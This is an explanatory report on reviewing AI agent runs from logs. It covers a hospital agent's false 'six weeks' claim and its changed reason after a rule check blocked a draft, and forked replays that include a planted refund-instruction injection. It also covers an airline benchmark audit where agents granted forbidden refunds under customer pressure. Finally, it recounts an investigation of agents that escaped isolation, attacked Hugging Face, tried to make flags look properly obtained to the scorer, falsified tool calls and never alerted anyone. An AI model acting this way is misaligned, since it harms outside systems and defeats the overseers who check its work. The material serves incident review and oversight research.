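The record of the scan run shows one of many paths the agent could have taken from the same chart. The false "six weeks" in the first draft may be an error the agent makes once in a thousand runs, or one it makes a third of the time when a policy asks for more physiotherapy than the patient has had. The entries for E4 would be identical in both cases. The hospital could accept the rare error, since a check caught it, but the frequent one is a reason to stop using the agent.

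Records of other patients' requests can show how often the rule check blocks a draft overall, but each request has a different chart, and a rare combination of chart and policy may occur only once. The engineer can rerun that combination as often as they like, but they need many runs. If a fault has a 6% chance of occurring in each run, there is about a one in twenty chance that it won't occur in any of 50 runs.

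New runs are also the best way to test a cause. The record shows that the agent changed its reason after the block, but not that the block caused the change. An engineer could remove the block message, have the agent write the second draft again many times, and see whether it still changed its reason to leg weakness. Ren and colleagues suggest the same kind of test for their invented share purchase, repeating the decision with and without the altered headline. A record also can't show what would have happened if a fact had been different, such as what the agent would have written if the note had said "suspected Guillain-Barré syndrome".

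### Forks and causal tests

A fork suits these questions better than a rerun from the beginning, because it restores the recorded run up to the step in question and runs the agent live only from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses forks to find the step that caused a failure. In its example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, pays, and writes a confirmation. The payment is the harmful step, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

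The software can make five kinds of change at a chosen step:

| Change | What the engineer could do in the scan run |
|---|---|
| Let the model choose again from the same state | Have it write the second draft again |
| Force a different action | Make the agent reopen the chart after the block |
| Replace a tool's result | Return an examination note that doesn't mention Guillain-Barré syndrome |
| Edit the history | Remove the block message |
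| Use a different model from that step on | Let the newer model write the second draft |

After each change, the agent runs live from that point many times, and a scoring rule classifies each outcome as good or bad. This gives the proportion of good and bad outcomes, with a margin of error. Shah prefers fixed scoring rules to another model's judgment, which would add its own errors.

The first kind of change shows which step mattered, but it can mislead. Suppose the hospital counts a request as bad if it doesn't mention possible Guillain-Barré syndrome, and an engineer continues the run 100 times from each of four steps. The numbers are invented.

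| The agent chooses again from | Bad requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| E2, opening the chart | 55 |
| E4a, writing the first draft | 60 |
| E5, writing the second draft | 60 |
| E7, sending the request | 100 |

Choosing again at E2, where the agent opens the chart, prevents the most bad requests. But every run that restarts there also writes a new second draft at E5, so the figure includes the effect of both steps. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the last step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. Here that is E5. By E7 the text is fixed, and choosing again makes no difference.

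The method has trouble when two faults cause a failure only in combination. The omission in the second draft might have reached the insurer only because no check stopped it, and testing one step at a time would then attribute the whole failure to each fault. For these cases, the software tries the steps in many combinations and averages each step's contribution, a calculation known as the Shapley value. In a simulated process where a failure occurred only if two steps went wrong, it assigned them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

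That test and the others in the paper used simulated processes with a known cause, and the demonstrations used imitation tools. They show that the calculations work, but not yet that the method finds the right step in a real hospital agent's run. A fork of the scan run would also have to assume how the nurse would respond to each draft. The table above assumes the nurse would approve any draft, but the real nurse might have rejected some.

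#### Why the software reports a match rate

Before changing anything, an engineer needs to know how closely the model repeats its recorded choices. A provider's model may not repeat them exactly, so Shah doesn't claim that a run is reproducible. The software reports a match rate, which measures how often the replayed actions agree with the recorded ones.

The match rate, the share of recorded actions the model repeats when nothing has changed, helps a reviewer interpret reruns in which something has. If the model repeats 95% of its actions with nothing changed, and only 40% after the engineer removes the block message, the message probably mattered. If it repeats only 45% with nothing changed, a fall to 40% is very little evidence that the message mattered. A low match rate can also be a sign that the provider has changed the model since the original run. Shah found that a model on a local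 machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed seed, repeated its actions exactly.

### The scan request after the policy and the model have changed

Suppose a complaint about the scan request arrives nine months later. The provider has retired the model, and version 8 of the insurer's policy requires only four weeks of physiotherapy. An engineer reruns the request with the original chart and today's agent. The first draft correctly gives four weeks, passes the check and goes to a nurse.

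A manager could take this as proof that the fault has gone. But the agent wrote "six weeks" when the policy demanded more than the chart contained, and under version 8 this patient never puts it in that position. The rerun has removed the temptation along with the old model. The engineer would learn more by changing one thing at a time:

| What the engineer runs | What it could show | What remains unknown |
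|---|---|---|
| New model, policy 8, today's chart | What the hospital would send now | Almost everything about the original run |
| New model, policy 7, saved chart | Whether today's agent still writes "six weeks" under the old conditions | Whether the old model did so often |
| Old model, policy 8, saved chart | Whether the new policy alone would have prevented the false draft | How often it occurred under policy 7 |
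| Old model, policy 7, saved chart | How often the original agent wrote "six weeks" | Why it did so in this particular run |

The last two rows are possible only if the hospital has its own copy of the old model or the provider makes it available again, so the second row is likely to be the most useful in practice. If the new model wrote "six weeks" in 30 of 100 runs, the hospital's instructions to the agent or the wording of the chart would be a likely cause, and the hospital would have a fault that still needs fixing. If the new model never wrote "six weeks", the reviewer couldn't tell whether it is better than the old model or the original draft was a rare slip.

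Even the last row shows only how the model tends to behave. If the old model wrote "six weeks" in 30 of 100 runs, the false draft would not be a fluke, but the runs would not show what the nurse approved or whether the patient's leg was weak.

### Matching the method to the question

Model calls can be cheap. In Khatchadourian's banking tests, 1,080 simulated conversations cost about $27, mostly with an inexpensive model. At that rate, the 400 continuations in the invented test above would cost about $10. Paying an engineer to restore the saved data and build a safe test copy would cost far more.

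The privacy risk grows with the number of runs. Each run may send the patient's chart to the model's provider again, and each leaves a new trace containing chart extracts that the hospital has to protect and eventually delete. The engineer also has to reset the test copy after every run, or the next run could read what the previous one changed.

| Review question | Method | Cost | Privacy | Safety |
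|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the nurse approve the text that the hospital sent? | Reading | Minutes of a reviewer's time | Fingerprints are enough | No risk of a new action |
| Did the agent have the examination note when it wrote the second draft? | Reading, with the state rebuilt if necessary | Minutes, or longer if a program has to rebuild the state | A clinical reviewer sees chart text | No risk of a new action |
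| Does the scaffold's code call the rule check on the second draft? | Playback | An engineer's time and a working copy of the old scaffold | Needs the full saved text, which can stay inside the hospital | Low risk if playback stops at any unmatched call |
| How often does the agent omit the other possible cause after this block? | Fork before E5 | Dozens or hundreds of continuations | Chart text goes to the model again each time | Needs a test copy with sending off |
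| Did the block message make the agent change its reason? | Two sets of forks, with and without the message | Twice as many continuations | The same, with twice as many new traces | Needs a test copy with sending off |
| Would today's agent still write "six weeks"? | Live rerun from E1, with the saved chart and policy 7 | Many complete runs | Chart text may go to a new provider | Highest risk, since every tool is live unless the engineer replaces it |

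## Two reviews carried out from records

Two reviews published in 2026 relied on saved runs, without running the agents again. One checked the scores of airline customer service agents. The other reconstructed how hundreds of agents came to break into another company's systems, although the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the agents.

### The airline customer service study

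τ-Bench Airline is a version of τ-bench, the customer service test whose runs Kekatos and colleagues searched for approvals. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to keep to a written policy. Software then compares its actions with an answer key and marks the task as passed or failed.

Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on the 50 tasks. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so their scores are outdated, but most of the faults the study found are in the test and would also affect newer models.

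The score was pass^5, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in five attempts out of five. For a task with *n* attempts and *c* successes, the chance that five attempts picked at random all succeeded is C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5), where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from *n*. The score is the average of this chance over all tasks. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time on every task would score only about 59%.

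The review had four steps:

1. The researchers looked for tasks that agents almost never passed (under 5% of attempts), and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Both patterns suggest a fault in the task.
2. They used these logs to write a set of questions about a failed run. Did the agent keep to the policy? Did it do what the customer asked? If so, did the answer key contradict the policy or the database, or could the request reasonably mean something else?
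3. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered these questions from the full log, the policy and the answer key, and had to cite passages from the log.
4. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

#### What the scores had hidden

Half of the 50 tasks turned out to be flawed.

| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key requires the agent to cancel a ticket that meets none of the policy's conditions for cancelling |
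| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The simulated customer confuses the direction of a flight |
| The database, a tool or the grading is faulty | 8 | The grading software marks correct cancellations as wrong |

In the first group, an agent could fail because it followed the rules. When Kirgis and colleagues left out all 25 flawed tasks, the average rate of success on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure was therefore nearly 50% too low.

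The 40% covers only the sound half of the test. If all 50 tasks counted equally, the agents must have averaged about 1.6% on the flawed half, and nobody knows how they would have done on repaired versions of those tasks. The review's questions also applied only to failed runs, so it could find correct work that the software had marked wrong, but not incorrect work that the software had passed. If the sound half contains some undeserved passes, 40% is too high.

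The manual check changed the result a good deal. Of the three reviews below, the language models did two, and the third is an earlier manual review at Amazon that Kirgis and colleagues found after finishing their own.

| Reader | Tasks called flawed | Confirmed by Kirgis and colleagues | Flawed tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Amazon's reviewers | 24 | 20 | 5 |

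The models missed very few flawed tasks, but one wrongly marked 12 sound tasks as flawed and the other 9. A review that relied on GPT-5 alone would have reported that 70% of the tasks were flawed instead of 50%. The manual count is also open to dispute, since the two groups of people disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks.

The scores also did not show a failure that would cost an airline money. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. A language model searched the runs of these tasks for cases where the agent gave in and granted an undue credit, refund or upgrade. A case counted only if a clear policy applied, the customer had pushed against it, and the agent then broke it. Errors made without pressure, such as cancelling a booking by mistake, did not count.

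Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The ratio is rough, because it comes from 13 tasks and the comparison with human labels covered only the search for flawed tasks. Still, a company that compared only the two models' scores would have missed the difference.

### The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

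In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of its own agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task asks an agent to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret piece of text called a flag. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

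METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results of an outside review. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

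The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance, including what the agents did and in what order, what reasons they gave, whether they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

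They had three main sources:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and its written reasoning, and often millions of tokens long
- 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, most of them fragments of files, which made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not fork these runs or test how often the model would behave like this.

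#### What the records established

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. One agent that didn't lead the attack had earlier given hundreds of assignments to other agents, and for a time it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

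The records also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR found that the agents mainly sought information about how the scoring software worked. They could already produce the flags, but their reasoning shows that they expected the software to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

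The agents' messages support this self-report. Most of the coordinating agent's assignments to other agents were about ways to make a flag look properly obtained, and it wrote them as instructions to those agents, not as an explanation to a reviewer.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

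At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those the analysis had identified as leading the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know which one or why.

#### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

The investigators wrote a report after each visit, and the versions differ mainly because the records did.

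| Visit | Transcripts | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions, because the investigators could not tell how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | A clearer view of the agents' reasoning, but evidence that most of the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A chronology of the large joint projects, with the writers and readers of many messages |

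OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but later checks showed that they held only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the ExploitGym runs from those dates if they mentioned the message board. This added agents that had influenced events without leaving the expected signs of an intrusion.

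The fuller set also showed that a recurring word on the board was the name of an agent. The investigators had thought it was the name of a phase in a joint project.

#### Missing records

To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and had AI agents look for the point in the transcripts where each one was written. The agents found the exact action for 93 messages, a likely author for six more, and nothing for the remaining one.

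METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. These estimates are less certain than they appear, because they rest on a sample of 100. Finding 99 authors is consistent with a true share of about 95% to almost 100%, and finding 93 actions is consistent with a share of about 86% to 97%.

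The method worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records, so a gap in one could show up in the other. It could not reveal an agent that never posted, and it did not cover messages sent by other routes, though scans of the transcripts suggested that these were a small minority.

Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' working environments were reset, which wiped recent steps from both the transcript and the agent's memory. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that later found them on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember writing them. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts appear to have been cut off early.

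The investigators also could not be sure that the surviving records were unaltered. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the system to make deleting messages feasible. The investigators found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and think it unlikely that anything important changed. A copy made elsewhere while the agents were running would have given them stronger evidence for this.

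#### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. To put events in order, the investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance when it checked the date on its computer. They spaced the steps between two such moments evenly in time. If step *a* happened at time *t*ₐ and step *b* at time *t*ᵦ, the estimated time of a step *n* between them is *t*ₐ + (*n* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) × (*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ).

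They tested this by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so the test mostly measures accuracy where the method works best. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

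Timestamps with errors of 12 seconds are accurate enough to show that the attack grew over a morning. They would not be accurate enough for the scan case, where the nurse's approval came three seconds before the sending, because a compliance officer could not tell which came first.

#### AI analysts and their errors

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, rated what they found from 1 to 5 and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but say they often had to rely on the agents' conclusions. They did not have time to read much of the output from some searches.

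The analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another analyst to look at the case, and it suggested that the earlier account might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

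GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, although Ren and colleagues advise using a reviewing model from a different family. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis, though it noticed no specific case. The investigators expect that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say an inquiry of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI.

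These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Thousands of surviving messages show that the agents worked together, so a few misread transcripts would not change that conclusion. Findings that something was rare or absent are less certain. The searches turned up very little reasoning about hiding from people, but the investigators warn that they may have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

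#### Questions outside the scope

The agreement with OpenAI left out several questions that a reader of the report would probably ask:

- whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how training produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it
- how well the safeguards worked and how far the break-in reached
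- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The review's date range also excluded both, so the investigators did not examine them.

More transcripts from the same week would not have answered most of these questions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, to interview staff, and to use AI classifiers to count similar incidents in the training data. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation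 to take weeks or months.

Anthropic's review of its own agents shows how being able to restart a model can change a review's conclusions. In four incidents, its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first judged from the models' written reasoning that they had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It then restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and says it should not have made such strong claims from what the model wrote.

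Anthropic's review also shows that finding the right transcripts is hard even for a company that has all of them. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that included the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity. METR is to investigate these incidents under an eight-week agreement that the parties can extend. The agreement gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

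### How the two reviews compare

| | Airline study | OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 13 models on 50 short tasks | About 1,300 very long runs and 1.2 million board entries |
| Access | Logs, policy and answer key | Records supplied by OpenAI, and conversations with its staff, but no use of the main model |
| Checked by hand | Every task | Selected passages |
| What the reviewers had to show | How many tasks were flawed, and how far this lowered the scores | What happened, in what order and for what stated reasons |
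| Most likely remaining error | Undeserved passes that nobody looked for | Events that the AI analysts missed or misdescribed |

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a review's burden of proof depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find out whether an agent has ever deleted a database, a few confirmed cases are enough. The search should then miss as few cases as possible, because people can easily discard false alarms. If the aim is to estimate how common something is or what effect it has, false alarms and missed cases both distort the answer.

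By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at finding flawed tasks but poor at estimating how common they were. It found 24 of the 25 flawed tasks, and a person could have ruled out its nine false alarms in an afternoon. But its own count would have overstated the flawed share, at 66%. METR's estimate of the share of agents interested in altering their transcripts was similarly uncertain, ranging from 20% with a strict search to about 50% with looser ones.

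### What a hospital or company can use

The 100-message sample is the easiest method to copy. A hospital could pick 100 requests at random from the insurer's own list and search its own logs for the run that sent each one. If it found all 100, the share of requests with no record would probably be below 3%. If it found only 80, it could not trust any figure calculated from those logs.

How the hospital picks runs for review matters as much. If it reviews only blocked drafts and complaints, it will repeat the mistake made with the first 285 transcripts and miss trouble that left no obvious sign. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixing random picks with deliberate ones, such as runs that nearly reached a limit, runs that finished in suspiciously few steps, and rare but serious kinds of case. It also recommends reading some logs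 in full before automating anything. In the paper's example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of the runs in which an agent had refused to continue, because models refuse in many ways.

For the scan agent, a monthly sample might include some blocked drafts, some approvals that took only a few seconds, and some requests that went through without incident. Reviewing the last group would show whether the rule check lets bad drafts pass, which the airline study's method could not have detected.

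The airline study also suggests a way to spot a faulty rule check. If the check blocked nearly every request of one type, and a better model didn't improve the results, the hospital should suspect the rule before paying for another model.

A hospital that uses a model to read its logs needs to compare the results with human judgments, including on runs the model did not flag, to find out what the model misses. For a single disputed run, the hospital may not need a model. The scan run has seven events, and a person can read them faster than they can check an AI-written account.

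Like OpenAI's investigators, the hospital also depends on someone else to choose the records. If the agent's supplier holds the logs, the hospital should ask for all runs between two dates, or all runs that involved a particular system, rather than the runs the supplier considers relevant. It should write down its questions first, as the investigators did, and say in its report which questions it left out.

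Other parts of the two reviews do not suit a hospital. Few hospitals could spend $400,000 on analysis or interview the people who built the model. A hospital should not have to rebuild its timeline from stray clock readings, because its software can record the time of every action at almost no cost. The airline study depended on an answer key and several attempts at each task, but a hospital has no key and only one real run per request. The insurer's decision is a poor substitute for a key, because an insurer can refuse a sound request or approve one that cites a weakness the patient does not have. To learn how often the agent is right, the hospital needs clinicians to judge a random sample of requests against the charts.
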